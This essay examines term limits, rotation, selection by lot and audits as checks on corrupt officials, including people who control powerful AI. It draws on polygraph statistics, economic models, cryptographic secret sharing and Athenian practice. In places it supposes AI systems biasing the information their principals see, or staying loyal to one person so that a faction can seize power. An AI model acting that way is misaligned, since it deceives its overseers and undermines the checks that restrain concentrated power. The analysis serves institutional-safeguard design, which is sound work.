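# Rotation, term limits and selection by lot as checks on people who hold power, including power over AI

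## Screening people and limiting offices

Rotation, term limits, selection by lot and staggered terms are rules about offices that apply to everyone who holds them, honest or not. The more familiar safeguard is vetting, or screening, which means judging individuals before or during their service and excluding those who seem untrustworthy. Vetting works only if someone can tell good people from bad, while limits on offices are meant to work even when nobody can. Many institutions use both. A government may run background checks on its officials and also move them to a new post every few years.

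The question now also applies to AI. A principal is a person or body whose instructions an AI system is meant to follow, such as the company that trains it, the agency that deploys it or the person typing. Even the most powerful principals now need thousands of people to help them run a giant company, invade a country or launch a coup, and those people can refuse. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025 that this dependence may end. If AI systems could do most of the work, a small group could do these things without all those people. Leaders with money and computing power could also add workers by copying AI systems. The people at the top of an organisation might replace employees with AI systems loyal to them personally, and one faction might then force out the rest.

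Hadshar presents this as a forecast. She would not worry much about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed as it was when she spoke. She also accepts that nearly everyone, including much of today's elite, would lose from such an outcome and so has a reason to prevent it. She doubts they would manage it in time, because laws, elections and strikes developed over centuries to suit human speeds, and people may not notice the change or may accept a share of the gains. Even if parts of the forecast are wrong, fewer people may soon be involved in carrying out a principal's order, so it matters more what sort of person gives it.

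A corrupted principal is one who misuses the position. Those who choose the principal may choose badly, perhaps because the candidate wanted the post for the wrong reasons and hid them, or a decent person may change in office. Power alone can change someone once subordinates stop disagreeing. Flattery can add to this effect, and outsiders can bribe or threaten the principal. An AI system can also influence the person who directs it. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that people will have to rely on AI systems to filter what deserves their attention, and those filters may be biased. A principal who gets news, advice and drafts from the system he directs would be unusually exposed to such bias.

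### Why vetting misses rare faults

The clearest numbers on vetting come from research on lie detectors. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on whether polygraph tests can identify spies among government employees. Its committee considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and said that real polygraphs cannot be expected to do so well.

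If the examiners set the threshold to catch 80 percent of the spies, eight spies fail the test and two pass. About 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 1,598 people, also fail. Only about one in 200 people who fail is therefore a spy, and the test can't identify which one. If the examiners instead set the threshold to protect loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

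The test flags so many innocent people for each spy it catches mainly because spies are so rare. If the same test, with the looser threshold, were given to 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half were guilty, 4,000 guilty people and roughly 800 innocent ones would fail, so about 83 percent of those who failed would be guilty. The share of people who have the fault being tested for is called the base rate, and the National Research Council committee calculated that it affects the ratio of false alarms to real catches far more than either the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold. The committee added that the same arithmetic holds for any method of similar accuracy, and in 2003 it knew of no alternative that did better than the polygraph.

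It is unclear how much of this applies to people in charge of AI. The committee was worried largely about 1,598 careers under suspicion and the loss of good staff. Someone filling a single powerful post can turn away a sixth of the honest candidates if there are plenty of others. The looser threshold then does some good, because two of the 8,394 people who pass are spies, or about one in 4,200, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. Nobody knows the base rate of bad candidates among people who seek control of powerful AI. If it is much higher than one in 1,000, a failed test is stronger evidence, but more bad candidates also pass.

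Other weaknesses of vetting do not depend on the base rate. The committee warned that people can learn to alter the bodily responses a polygraph records, and that the people who pose serious threats have the strongest motive to learn. The same motive would apply to an interview or a reference check. The committee also thought that an agency which trusts its screen too much may relax its other precautions. Screening before employment predicts future conduct from past conduct, which may be quite different, so it can do little about a person who changes after getting the job. Repeating the test every year would help only if the test could detect the change. Whether a given screen works better than a short term of office depends on numbers such as the chance of detecting that change, and simple formal models can show how.

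### Four ways to limit an office

Rotation means moving people out of a post on a schedule, whatever their conduct. It is mainly meant to prevent capture, in which an office comes to serve an outside interest or a faction. It does this by interrupting the relationships officials form in a post. An inspector who changes district every three years may work for the same agency all his life, but anyone who had bought his favour has to start again with a stranger.

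A term limit caps how long, or how many times, one person may hold an office. A bad official who passed the vetting and a good one who went bad in the third year both leave on the same date, assuming they do leave. The cap limits the time available for harm but not how much harm a person can do in a month, which is a serious weakness where the office controls something fast and powerful.

Selection by lot, also called sortition, fills an office by random draw from a defined pool. Nobody can win a fair draw by campaigning or paying, so the people who want power most have the same chance as anyone else in the pool. But the draw doesn't screen out dishonest people. If one person in ten in the pool is dishonest, then on average so is one in ten of those who serve. Institutions often try to improve the odds by drawing from a screened pool, a list of people already judged eligible, which gives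 a good deal of power to whoever makes the list.

Staggered terms end at different times for different members of a body, so its members are never all replaced at once. In the US Senate, a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so a group has to keep winning for several rounds, whether it wants to take over the chamber or clear out a bad one.

These four rules don't require anyone to judge character, so they remove or pass over good people as readily as bad ones. People have long argued about whether the rules are worth that loss.

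### The dispute over rotation

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle reports that the democrats of his day held, as one principle of liberty, that all citizens should rule and be ruled in turn. They concluded that offices should be filled by lot, except those that need experience and skill, and that terms should be short. Except in military posts, nobody should hold the same office twice, or should do so only rarely. Citizens at large should examine the officials' accounts. The democrats' argument for lots and short terms was mainly about equality, since these gave every citizen a share in ruling, and they did not cite protection against corrupt officials as a reason.

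In the democracy that Aristotle himself thought best, citizens elect people of property or ability to the great offices and then call them to account. He wanted this scrutiny because where people may do just as they please, nothing restrains "the evil which is inherent in every man". He shared the suspicion of office-holders that lies behind term limits, but he relied on scrutiny to restrain them. He also wrote approvingly of Tarentum, which filled some offices by lot so that the people could take part and others by vote so that the state would be better run.

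The argument for rotation as a guard against corruption appears much more fully in the American debates of 1787 and 1788 over whether to ratify the new Constitution. In those debates, rotation meant a term limit with a compulsory break. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced, no delegate could sit in Congress for more than three years in any six. The Constitution had no such rule. In a letter of December 1787, which appears in Teaching American History's *The Jefferson Madison Exchange*, Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that he greatly disliked the omission, above all for the President, who he thought would always win re-election if the law allowed it.

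Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution as drafted, pressed the point hardest about the Senate, a small body with six-year terms. *Brutus, no. 16*, a newspaper essay published under a pen name, predicted that senators would have favours to give and therefore many powerful friends. Before long, people would think it a disgrace for a senator to lose his seat, and out of delicacy nobody would vote him out. Office-holders are now called entrenched when the people entitled to replace them find it hard to do so. Brutus wanted four-year terms, followed by perhaps three years in which the senator could not return.

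Federal Farmer, another pseudonymous writer, was more interested in what office does to people. In *Federal Farmer, no. 11* (1788), he described the second route to corruption, writing that "even good men in office, in time, imperceptibly lose sight of the people" and drift into harmful measures without any wicked intent. He proposed that anyone who had served four of the previous six years should be ineligible for two, and spend them at home among the people who had to live under the laws. He exempted large state legislatures with frequent elections, because their members changed anyway. He also exempted judges and heads of executive departments, because their work took many years to learn and they served under superiors who could dismiss them. Someone who controls a powerful AI system might well meet his condition about skill, but it is much less certain that anyone could dismiss that person.

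The *Debate in New York Ratifying Convention* records the two sides arguing on 24 and 25 June 1788 over a motion that nobody should serve as senator for more than six years in any twelve and that state legislatures could recall their senators. John Lansing, who supported the motion, argued against relying on character, saying that checks would be useless "if we were certain our rulers would be good men". On 25 June, Melancton Smith claimed that permanent bodies had generally either plotted to seize power or been torn apart by factions, and that rotation would help against both. He thought little would be lost, since the rule could exclude only two men per state at a time and any state had more than two men fit for the job.

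Robert R. Livingston, the state's chancellor, called the proposal "an absurd species of ostracism". He said it would remove officeholders just as they had learned the job and deny the people their right to choose. Lansing answered that New York already limited the terms of its sheriffs and coroners, and that nobody thought this had harmed the people's rights.

Alexander Hamilton had already published the most systematic attack on rotation, in March 1788, under the name Publius. Publius, in *The Federalist 72*, was writing about the President, and he listed five ill effects of barring a man from re-election:

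1. It weakens the motive for good conduct, because an official who must leave regardless gains nothing by deserving to stay. He will not begin long projects that someone else will finish or wreck.
2. It tempts him to steal while he can, or to hold on to power by force. A greedy man who hopes for another term has a reason to restrain himself, and a fixed exit removes it.
3. It throws away experience at the moment the official has acquired it.
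4. It may remove a particular person in an emergency, when the country most needs him.
5. It makes policy unstable, since new men bring new measures.

The first two items describe what economists now call the last-term effect, the change in conduct of someone who cannot be reappointed or re-elected. Hamilton also replied to the claim that exclusion makes the people safer. He argued that they need fear only a man of unusual ambition, who will be the most reluctant to leave office. If he is popular, the public may resent the rule and help him break it.

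Hamilton saw value in turnover. At the New York convention he praised the Senate's staggered terms as "an excellent invention for increasing the difficulty of combination", because any scheme to usurp power would lose some of its oldest supporters every two years and face newcomers in their place. But newcomers arrive only if sitting senators lose or retire. Brutus expected senators to stay for life, and if he was right, the staggered elections would bring in hardly any new people.

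Much of the disagreement is about whether those who decide on reappointment can see how the official has behaved and are free to say no. Hamilton's incentive works when both are true. Federal Farmer was thinking of a small body, far from the people who chose it, where neither could be taken for granted. The office of a principal who directs powerful AI may be closer to Federal Farmer's case, as Hadshar expects little openness by default about what AI systems can do or about the deals made over them. But Hamilton's warning about a man who will not leave office also applies more strongly to such a principal, who would have better means of staying than any eighteenth-century president. If the AI systems remain loyal to him after his term, the end of the term changes little.

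Neither side in 1788 had much evidence. Former members of Congress had told Lansing that the violent parties there would have lasted if rotation had not removed their members. Hamilton said that other states had suffered from rotation but gave no details. There is far more evidence now. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about bad candidates and corrupting offices. Athens, Venice and Florence used lots and short terms for generations, though historians can't observe how they would have fared without those rules. Experimenters have rotated officials in laboratory bribery games, where the stakes are small, and economists have measured what happened when governments and firms changed their rules on tenure. AI companies have published some of their rules for appointing and removing the people in charge. No one has yet tested any of these designs on people who control powerful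 AI.

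## What simple models say about screening, short terms and lots

In a simple model, one person at a time holds a post. Vetting is imperfect, so a share p of those who get the post are already corrupt. Honest holders turn corrupt while serving at a rate of h a year. Nobody notices, so a corrupt holder stays until the term ends after T years, when someone new from the same vetted pool takes over.

A holder is still honest t years into the term with probability (1 − p)e^(−ht). Averaging this over the whole term and subtracting the result from one gives the share of time that the post spends in corrupt hands:

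1 − (1 − p)(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

Reliability engineers make much the same calculation for safety equipment that stands idle until an accident. A part can fail without anyone knowing until the next test, so Zio (2025), in *Availability*, rates it by the fraction of time it is out of order. PTC's *Lambda-Tau Calculations*, a software manual, gives a rule of thumb for the average fraction, which is half the failure rate times the interval between tests. A handover is like a test that replaces the part whether or not it has failed, and for the post the rule becomes roughly p + hT/2, provided hT is small.

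Nobody has measured p or h for people who control powerful AI, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose p is 2 percent and h is 3 percent a year.

| Length of term | Share of time in corrupt hands | The same, with p halved to 1% | Chance of at least one corrupt holder in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 4 years | 7.7% | 6.7% | 50% |
| 10 years | 15.3% | 14.5% | 47% |
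| 20 years | 26.3% | 25.6% | 46% |

Cutting the term from 20 years to four reduces the corrupt share from about 26 percent to 7.7 percent. Halving the number of corrupt entrants while keeping the 20-year term reduces it only to 25.6 percent. Even perfect vetting would leave it near 25 percent, because most of the corrupt time comes from people who were honest when they arrived.

This result depends on how p compares with h. By the rule of thumb, each extra year of term adds about 1.5 percentage points to the corrupt share, while perfect vetting removes two points at most. Perfect vetting therefore reduces the corrupt share about as much as shortening the term by 16 months. If p were 10 percent and h only 1 percent, it would reduce the share as much as shortening the term by about 20 years. If people never changed in office, the corrupt share would equal p for any length of term, and only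 vetting could reduce it. Federal Farmer's claim that even good men in office gradually lose sight of the people implies that h is large.

Repeated vetting is the obvious alternative to a short term. Suppose holders may serve indefinitely but must take a test every year and leave at once if they fail. With the same p and h, the test would have to catch a corrupt holder about 31 percent of the time to match four-year terms in the long run. The National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph, which caught 20 percent of spies at its stricter threshold and 80 percent at its looser one, would give corrupt shares of about 12 percent and under 3 percent. But at the looser threshold, honest holders would fail so often that they would last only about six years on average, which is not far from a fixed term. These figures also assume that each year's test is an independent chance to catch a corrupt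 holder, whereas someone who has learned to beat the test would pass every time.

### Harm done in one act

The share of time a post is in corrupt hands is a sensible measure if harm builds up with time, as when a principal takes bribes every month or slowly fills an organisation with friends. It's a poor measure if a single order can do all the damage, because then it matters more whether anyone corrupt ever holds the post.

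Suppose each new holder has a chance p of being corrupt from the start, and an honest holder turns corrupt at a rate of h per year. Over Y years with n holders, the chance of at least one corrupt holder is 1 − (1 − p)^n × e^(−hY). Shorter terms don't change e^(−hY), since someone is always in the post and exposed to its temptations, but every handover brings in a new person who may be corrupt from the start. With p at 2 percent and h at 3 percent, the chance over 20 years is about 50 percent with five 4-year terms and 46 percent with one 20-year term. With p at 10 percent and h at zero, it is 41 percent with five 4-year terms and 10 percent with one 20-year term.

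Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor, made a similar point about treacherous employees in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017). He said such a threat may be improbable on any given day but very likely over a long period.

Most disasters probably fall between slow theft and a single order, because a corrupt holder needs some time to prepare. Suppose the preparation takes three years and must all happen within one person's term. The chance that someone completes it within 20 years is about 22 percent with 4-year terms and 41 percent with a 20-year term. With the same inputs, shorter terms start to help once the preparation takes longer than about p/h years, or eight months. If it takes more than four years, nobody serving a 4-year term can finish it unless a successor or the permanent staff carries on the work. If Hadshar's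 forecast is right, a leader may be able to prepare much faster, and terms would have to be shorter still to help.

### What officials do in their last term

So far we have assumed that h is the same whatever the rules of the office. Hamilton objected to rotation because he thought the rules change how people behave, and economists later built this effect into models of elections.

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro 1973) models an officeholder who acts in his own interest. Besides his salary he collects "political income", for example when contractors whom the government overpays send business to his law firm or promise him a job. This income rises with public spending, so he wants the government to spend more than voters want. Voters respond by setting a ceiling on spending and re-electing him only if he keeps to it.

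The officeholder can take as much as possible now and lose the post, or take less and keep it. Voters set the most he can take and still be re-elected, and they lower that limit until he is almost indifferent between the two. If his salary equals what he could earn elsewhere, he then takes a fraction 1 − e^(−rτ) of the maximum, where τ is the number of years between elections and r is the yearly rate at which he discounts future income. At a discount rate of 5 percent, he takes about 18 percent of the maximum with elections every four years and 10 percent with elections every two years. In his last term, voters can no longer threaten to deny him re-election, so he takes the maximum.

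Barro therefore favoured frequent elections, up to the point where the cost of holding them outweighs the gain, and opposed term limits. By his formula, an official who serves five 4-year terms and then retires takes on average about 35 percent of the maximum. A two-term limit would raise this to 59 percent, and a one-term limit to 100 percent. As a remedy, he discussed a reward that comes after the last term and depends on conduct during it, such as a pension or a later appointment from a political party.

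Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, pointed out that misbehavior may not be confined to the last term. If voters know that an official will misbehave in his final term, they have no reason to elect him to it. He can foresee this, so he has no reason to behave in the term before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn avoided the problem by giving his officeholders no known end date. He suggested thinking of them as parties, which last indefinitely and have to discipline their own members.

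Ferejohn's voters also know less than Barro's. They can't see what the official does, only how well off they are afterwards, which depends on both his effort and luck. They re-elect him if things go well enough. He does little if they set the standard too low, or so high that he gives up on re-election and enjoys the office while he has it. Ferejohn concluded that the best standard stays the same from term to term, but Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in his solution. Voters do better with a standard that becomes more lenient over time, because the prospect of an easier standard later makes the official work harder early on.

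In Ferejohn's model, all politicians have the same character, so voters only have to motivate them. *Term limits and electoral accountability* (Smart and Sturm, 2013) mixes good politicians with bad ones and reaches a more favorable conclusion about term limits. In each period the politician chooses between a usual action and an unusual one. Good politicians want whichever is right, while bad politicians want the unusual action too often. Voters see what the politician chose but not whether it was right.

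Without a term limit, politicians who care a lot about the future always choose the usual action, because they would look bad and lose office if they chose the unusual one. Good politicians therefore do the wrong thing whenever the unusual action is needed. Bad ones behave well enough, but voters never learn who they are. A two-term limit makes re-election worth less, so both types do what they want in their first term. Voters then re-elect only those who chose the usual action. This removes some good politicians but more bad ones, so those who reach a second term are better on average than newcomers.

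In a simple model, a two-term limit works best when vetting has already screened out most bad politicians. Suppose the unusual action is right 20 percent of the time, bad politicians want it 70 percent of the time, and politicians value the next term almost as much as the present one. Without a limit, politicians make the right choice 80 percent of the time. With a two-term limit, they make it about 92 percent of the time if four in five newcomers are good, but only 79 percent of the time if half are good.

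Smart and Sturm also found that two terms always beat one in their basic model, since a single term gives voters no chance to re-elect the better politicians. If politicians are impatient enough, no limit is best. A limit also doesn't help if politicians are patient and voters can see whether each decision was right, since voters could then vote out anyone who decided wrongly. A limit also reduces the value of office proportionately more for good politicians than for bad ones, which might discourage good people from standing.

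This may not carry over well to a principal who directs powerful AI. In Smart and Sturm's model, a bad politician who shows his true preferences in his first term does limited damage and then loses the post. If the first term is long enough for him to do something irreversible, voters learn his preferences too late to prevent it. Barro assumed that an incumbent can't interfere with elections or change who may stand in them. A principal with enough control over AI systems might be able to do both, and then the threat of losing office wouldn't restrain him even before his last term.

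Still, the last-term effect would have to be large to reverse the earlier comparison. The term-length formula depends only on the product of h and T, so 4-year terms do better than 20-year terms unless people in the 4-year posts turn corrupt more than five times as fast. Barro's official is worse than that, because he takes all he can in every last term, however honest he looked before. If most people were like him, a single short term would be no protection. Economists have since measured how real mayors and governors behave when they can't run again.

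### Drawing several people by lot

A lot that fills a single post does no better than its pool, but lots do much better when they fill a body that decides by majority. If 10 percent of a large pool is corrupt, the chance that at least three of five members are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or 0.86 percent. A three-member body would have a corrupt majority 2.8 percent of the time and a seven-member body 0.27 percent of the time. The gain comes from needing several of them to agree, and it shrinks quickly as the pool gets worse: with 30 percent corrupt, the five-member figure is 16 percent. If most of the pool is corrupt, a majority vote is worse than one random person. Similar sums apply to Venice, which chose its doge by alternating lots with votes.

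The five-member body also has a 41 percent chance of including at least one corrupt person. That is serious only if a single member can do harm alone, such as by leaking a secret or giving an order. Nuclear security experts have debated this risk. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards may make a nuclear site less secure. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, agreed that more guards mean a higher chance that one of them is working with terrorists, but replied that a larger force has enough people to post two wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. If each guard has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, both guards in a randomly chosen pair are corrupt only 1 percent of the time.

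These figures all assume that each member's corruption is independent of the others'. A fair draw makes that assumption more plausible, because nobody who wants control of the body gets to choose its members. If a single patron appointed all five, they might all share his loyalties, and five members would be little safer than one. Whoever screens the pool before a draw can cause the same problem.

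The members can also come under a shared pressure after the draw. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that something corrupts all of them at once, such as a threat to their families or a bribe big enough for everyone. The chance of a corrupt majority is then 5 percent plus 0.86 percent of the remaining 95 percent, or about 5.8 percent. Enlarging the body from five members to seven only lowers this to 5.3 percent, and no number of extra members can bring it below 5 percent. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a note about Sagan's paper, gives "common-mode problems" like this as his first reason for doubting extra guards. A body that oversees an AI system and also relies on it for briefings faces the same risk, since any bias in the system would reach every member.

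### Renewing shares before an attacker has enough of them

An attacker may also corrupt members one by one. If he can win over one member a year and the members of a five-person body serve for life, he has a majority within three years. If all five leave every year, he never controls more than one. Cryptographers have worked out this kind of defence in detail, though for computers that hold pieces of a secret key.

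The basic tool is secret sharing, which splits a secret among several holders so that any group of a certain size can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing. Adi Shamir's version hides the secret in a polynomial, in the simplest case a straight line. For example, suppose the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3x, using arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10 like hours on a clock. The holders' shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Any two shares determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. One share alone fits every possible secret equally well.

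In ordinary secret sharing, an attacker has the whole life of the secret to collect enough shares. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, studied a more dangerous attacker, who moves from machine to machine and can control only a certain fraction of them at any moment, but may infect all of them over time. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, credit them with the first scheme that protects a shared secret against this attacker.

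*Proactive Secret Sharing*, a 1995 paper by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, describes a version of secret sharing for long-lived secrets such as master keys. At the start of each period, such as a day or a week, the holders replace their shares without changing the secret. Each holder picks a random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is zero, privately sends every other holder the polynomial's value at that holder's position, and keeps the value at their own. Each holder then adds the values they received and the one they kept to their old share to get the new one, and erases the old share and the working. Nobody has to put the secret together to do this.

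If the random lines in the small example add up to 4x, the new line is 7 + 7x and the new shares are 3, 10 and 6. An attacker who stole the first holder's share before the renewal and the second holder's share after it has 10 and 10. The line through those two points gives the wrong secret, 10. To learn the true secret, he needs two shares from the same period. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If the holders renew their shares every week, the attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough machines.

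The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays below the threshold in every period. Herzberg and colleagues require that he control fewer than half of the machines at a time. A machine that he controls during a renewal counts as corrupt both before and after it, so a badly protected renewal can put him over the threshold in two periods. Ostrovsky and Yung assume that machines recover at least as fast as the attacker infects new ones. To recover, a machine restarts with clean software from memory that he can't alter, which requires some trusted hardware. Herzberg and colleagues also need some trust in whoever manages the system. A corrupt official can't be restarted like a machine, so an institution has to replace him, and his replacement may be corrupt too.

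Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on earlier schemes of this kind and proposed changes to stop them. The 1995 scheme also relies on a common clock and on messages arriving promptly, which an attacker might disrupt. In *APSS*, Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse designed a protocol without those assumptions, so it can survive some attacks that slow machines down or delay messages.

The protection also depends on the holders destroying their old shares. The secret never changes, so in the small example an attacker who broke into two machines today and found shares from the same week last year would have the key, however often the holders had renewed their shares since. Ostrovsky and Yung say that protection against a moving attacker is impossible unless machines can erase part of their memory. A computer can do this on command, but a person leaving office may keep a password, a copy of a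 model or the loyalty of an AI system, and someone else has to make sure that none of these still works.

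## Athens: lots, one-year terms and audits on leaving office

In the fourth century BC, Athens filled most of its public offices by lot for one-year terms and made every office-holder account for his conduct when he left. The main description of the system is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, traditionally attributed to Aristotle, though *The Public Payment of Magistrates* (2014) follows the historian P. J. Rhodes in crediting it to one of Aristotle's pupils. *Misthos for Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens* (Hansen 2014) dates the democracy of this period to 403–322 BC. Only men of citizen birth could take part.

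### Councillors, presidents and boards

The Council of 500 prepared the business of the Assembly, the meeting open to all citizens. The Assembly could vote only on matters the Council had considered first. Each of the city's ten tribes, the administrative divisions of its citizens, supplied fifty councillors by lot. These groups of fifty took turns running daily business for 35 or 36 days each, in an order also settled by lot.

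Every day these fifty men got a new president, again by lot. He kept the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that held the state's treasure and records for one night and one day, and could never hold the post again. The ten turns added up to 354 days, so 354 of the 500 councillors must have held the keys each year. If 2 percent of them were dishonest, a dishonest man had the keys about seven times a year. The rule made sense only because nobody could do much with the keys in a day. The president also had to stay in the councillors' dining hall with a third of the fifty, whom he chose.

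Besides its councillors, Athens had magistrates who ran markets, prisons, temples, roads and much else. Hansen (1980), in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*, argued that there were about 700 of them, twice the usual estimate. He found between 412 and 458 in the surviving sources and inferred most of the rest from temples that must have had officials no text mentions. If he is right, about 8 percent of citizens over thirty, the minimum age, held an office or a Council seat in any year.

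Most magistrates served for one year and could not hold the same office again, while councillors could serve twice. The rule prevented a man from keeping a particular post, but he could apply for a different one later, and Hansen thought that a small group of active citizens may have done this every second year.

Most magistrates also sat on boards, typically of ten men, one from each tribe. The ten Receivers-General, for example, met in the Council chamber to take in payments owed to the state. They crossed each debt off a tablet that a public clerk brought and then took back. They divided the money among the magistrates the same day. The next day they read the list of allocations aloud and asked whether anyone knew of wrongdoing. To steal, a member had to deceive his nine colleagues and the Council and keep the theft from showing in the clerk's records.

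### The allotment machine

Athenians made their most elaborate draws for the law courts, where juries of 201 to 1,500 citizens decided cases. They used a machine called a kleroterion. Greek Reporter's *The 2,500-Year-Old Machine That Helped Ancient Greeks Fight Corruption* (2026) describes it as an upright slab with rows of slots on the front and a tube fixed to the side. Combined with Aristotle's account, which dates from the last years of the democracy, the procedure on a court day went roughly like this:

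1. Each juror brought a ticket with his name, his father's name, his home district and one of ten letters, and dropped it into a chest marked with his letter. Each tribe had its own entrance and its own ten chests.
2. An attendant shook the chests, and an archon, one of the nine senior magistrates, drew one ticket from each. The man whose ticket came out hung the other tickets from that chest in the column for that letter. Aristotle says that the Athenians drew him by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might tamper with the results.
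3. The archon put black and white balls into the tube, with one white ball for every five jurors needed. Each ball decided the fate of a whole row of five men across the columns. A white ball meant that they all served, and a black one that they all went home.
4. Each man chosen drew a lettered counter, which told him which court to go to, and showed it to the archon. Nobody could then collect jurors of his choice in one court.
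5. An attendant gave the juror a staff in the colour of his court, so that he would stand out if he went into another.
6. Once the courts were full, officials drew lots to decide which magistrate would preside in which court. Each presiding magistrate then drew the jurors who would run the water-clock that timed the speeches and count the votes.

*Kleroterion Rekonstruktionsbericht* (2023), a report on a digital reconstruction of the machine used to draw jurors, gives it 250 slots in five columns of 50. The report cautions that nobody can be completely sure how the draw worked. With that layout, an archon who needed 50 jurors would have used 10 white balls and 40 black ones. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* describes some of the layers of chance in the selection as seemingly redundant.

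The main threat was a litigant who wanted to buy a verdict. He couldn't know who would judge his case until the morning of the trial, so he had to bribe people across the whole pool. If he bribed 30 percent of it, the chance that bribed men would form a majority of a 201-man jury drawn at random was less than one in ten million. The machine weakened this protection slightly by choosing men five at a time, since bribed men whose tickets hung in the same row would be chosen or rejected together. But arranging this would have required several ticket-hangers to cooperate, and they had only just learned that they had the job.

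After the draw, a briber had at most a few hours to reach the jurors. Jurors voted with small bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem and one with a solid stem, and covered the stems with their fingers so that a briber couldn't see how a juror he had paid voted.

The lot was easier to corrupt where the pool was small. The home districts, called demes, once drew some of the magistrates themselves, and Aristotle reports that they used to sell the posts. The city moved those draws to the much larger tribes, but left the demes in charge of choosing councillors and dockyard guards. *From the Whole Citizen Body?* (Taylor 2007) mentions a claim by the orator Aeschines that his rival Demosthenes got onto the Council by bribing other men of his deme not to stand. The draw itself can be fair even then, because this kind of cheating happens before it.

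### Checks before, during and after office

A man chosen by lot had to pass the dokimasia, a scrutiny of his fitness, before taking office. For most magistrates it took place in a law court, but the nine archons had to pass it twice, first before the Council and then in court. Examiners asked an archon who his parents and grandfathers were, whether he had a family tomb, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and served on the required military campaigns. He had to bring witnesses, and anyone could accuse him. The jurors voted even if nobody accused him, in case a bad candidate had got rid of his accusers. The examiners asked about citizenship and conduct but did not test whether he could do the job.

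Ten times a year, once in each tribe's turn to preside over the Council, the Assembly voted on whether the magistrates were doing their duty and should stay in office. Ten councillors chosen by lot also checked the magistrates' accounts in each of these periods. Any citizen could report a magistrate for breaking the law.

Everyone who had held an office faced an audit on leaving it, called the euthynai. He gave his accounts to ten auditors, drawn by lot, who brought him before a court. A man convicted of embezzling or taking bribes had to repay ten times the amount. For three days after he passed the audit, anyone could still bring a complaint to an examiner, who sat in public during market hours beside the statue of the tribe's hero. If the examiner found the complaint valid, the man could go back to court.

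In a one-year office that nobody could repeat, every term was a last term, so the Athenians couldn't threaten a man with losing re-election. The audit let them threaten him with punishment afterwards. With tenfold repayment, a thief who cared only about money and could pay would lose on average if his chance of conviction was above 10 percent. Nobody knows whether it was. The Athenians also used something like the reward after office that Barro discussed, since councillors lost their customary gift if they failed to hand over finished warships to the next Council.

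An audit on leaving office suits positions where the harm is mostly missing money, which auditors can count and a culprit can repay. It protects less against an official who can do irreparable harm during his year or avoid the audit altogether. An audit of someone who had controlled an AI system would also have to check for any access he had kept.

### The pilot objection and the elected generals

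The Greeks drew lots long before they had democracy. Books and Ideas cites the *Iliad*, where warriors shake lots in a helmet to choose a champion. The Athenian democrats used lots because they wanted citizens to take turns in ruling, as Aristotle reported in *Politics*. The *Constitution of the Athenians* adds a reason to do with corruption. It approves of moving the Council's judicial powers to the people at large, because money and influence corrupt small bodies more easily than large ones. A jury drawn by lot also took over the choice of plans for public buildings, because people thought the Council had shown favouritism.

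Socrates is the best-known critic of selection by lot. According to one of his accusers, he taught his companions that it was foolish to appoint officials by lot when nobody would choose a pilot, a builder or a flute-player that way, though their mistakes do far less harm than mistakes in government. Another Greek writer of about the same period asked why supporters of the lot did not also use it to assign jobs to their household slaves, which could leave the cook driving the team and the driver cooking.

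Where skill was essential, the Athenians largely chose officials by election, including all their military officers, the designers of their warships, the treasurer of the military fund and the superintendent of springs. The ten generals could serve any number of times, so the office with the most dangerous powers was also one of the few with no limit on terms. The Assembly relied on being able to remove them. If a general lost one of the ten yearly votes of confidence, he went on trial, and he got his command back only if the jury acquitted him. The Athenians fined and deposed even Pericles near the end of his career. Elections did not guarantee honest men. The orator Isocrates, cited by Taylor, complained that Athenians punished bribery with death but elected the most obvious offenders as generals.

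Socrates' comparison with a pilot rarely fits the other offices, because an allotted magistrate had nine colleagues, a narrow task and often only a few days' work a month. He could also rely on clerks, since some boards had paid secretaries. The young Aeschines made his living as secretary to several boards. These clerks may well have known more about the work than the magistrates they served, and a dishonest clerk could have stayed in his job after many honest boards had left office.

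Athens gave large questions to large bodies. In *Politics*, Aristotle discusses the argument that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few good ones, much as a feast to which many contribute can be better than one that a single person pays for. But he thought it unsafe to let ordinary people hold the highest offices. This argument therefore answers Socrates' objection only where many people decide together. Someone who alone gives orders to a powerful AI system is more like a general than like one of ten market inspectors, and for generals even the Athenians preferred elections and quick removal.

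### What the Athenian record can show

The restored democracy used lots, one-year terms and audits together for about eighty years, and it ended after Macedon defeated Athens in war. This is good evidence that a state can function with most of its offices filled by amateurs drawn by lot, but much weaker evidence that the lot kept people honest. Most surviving sources are descriptions of the rules or speeches attacking an opponent, and neither shows how often officials stole.

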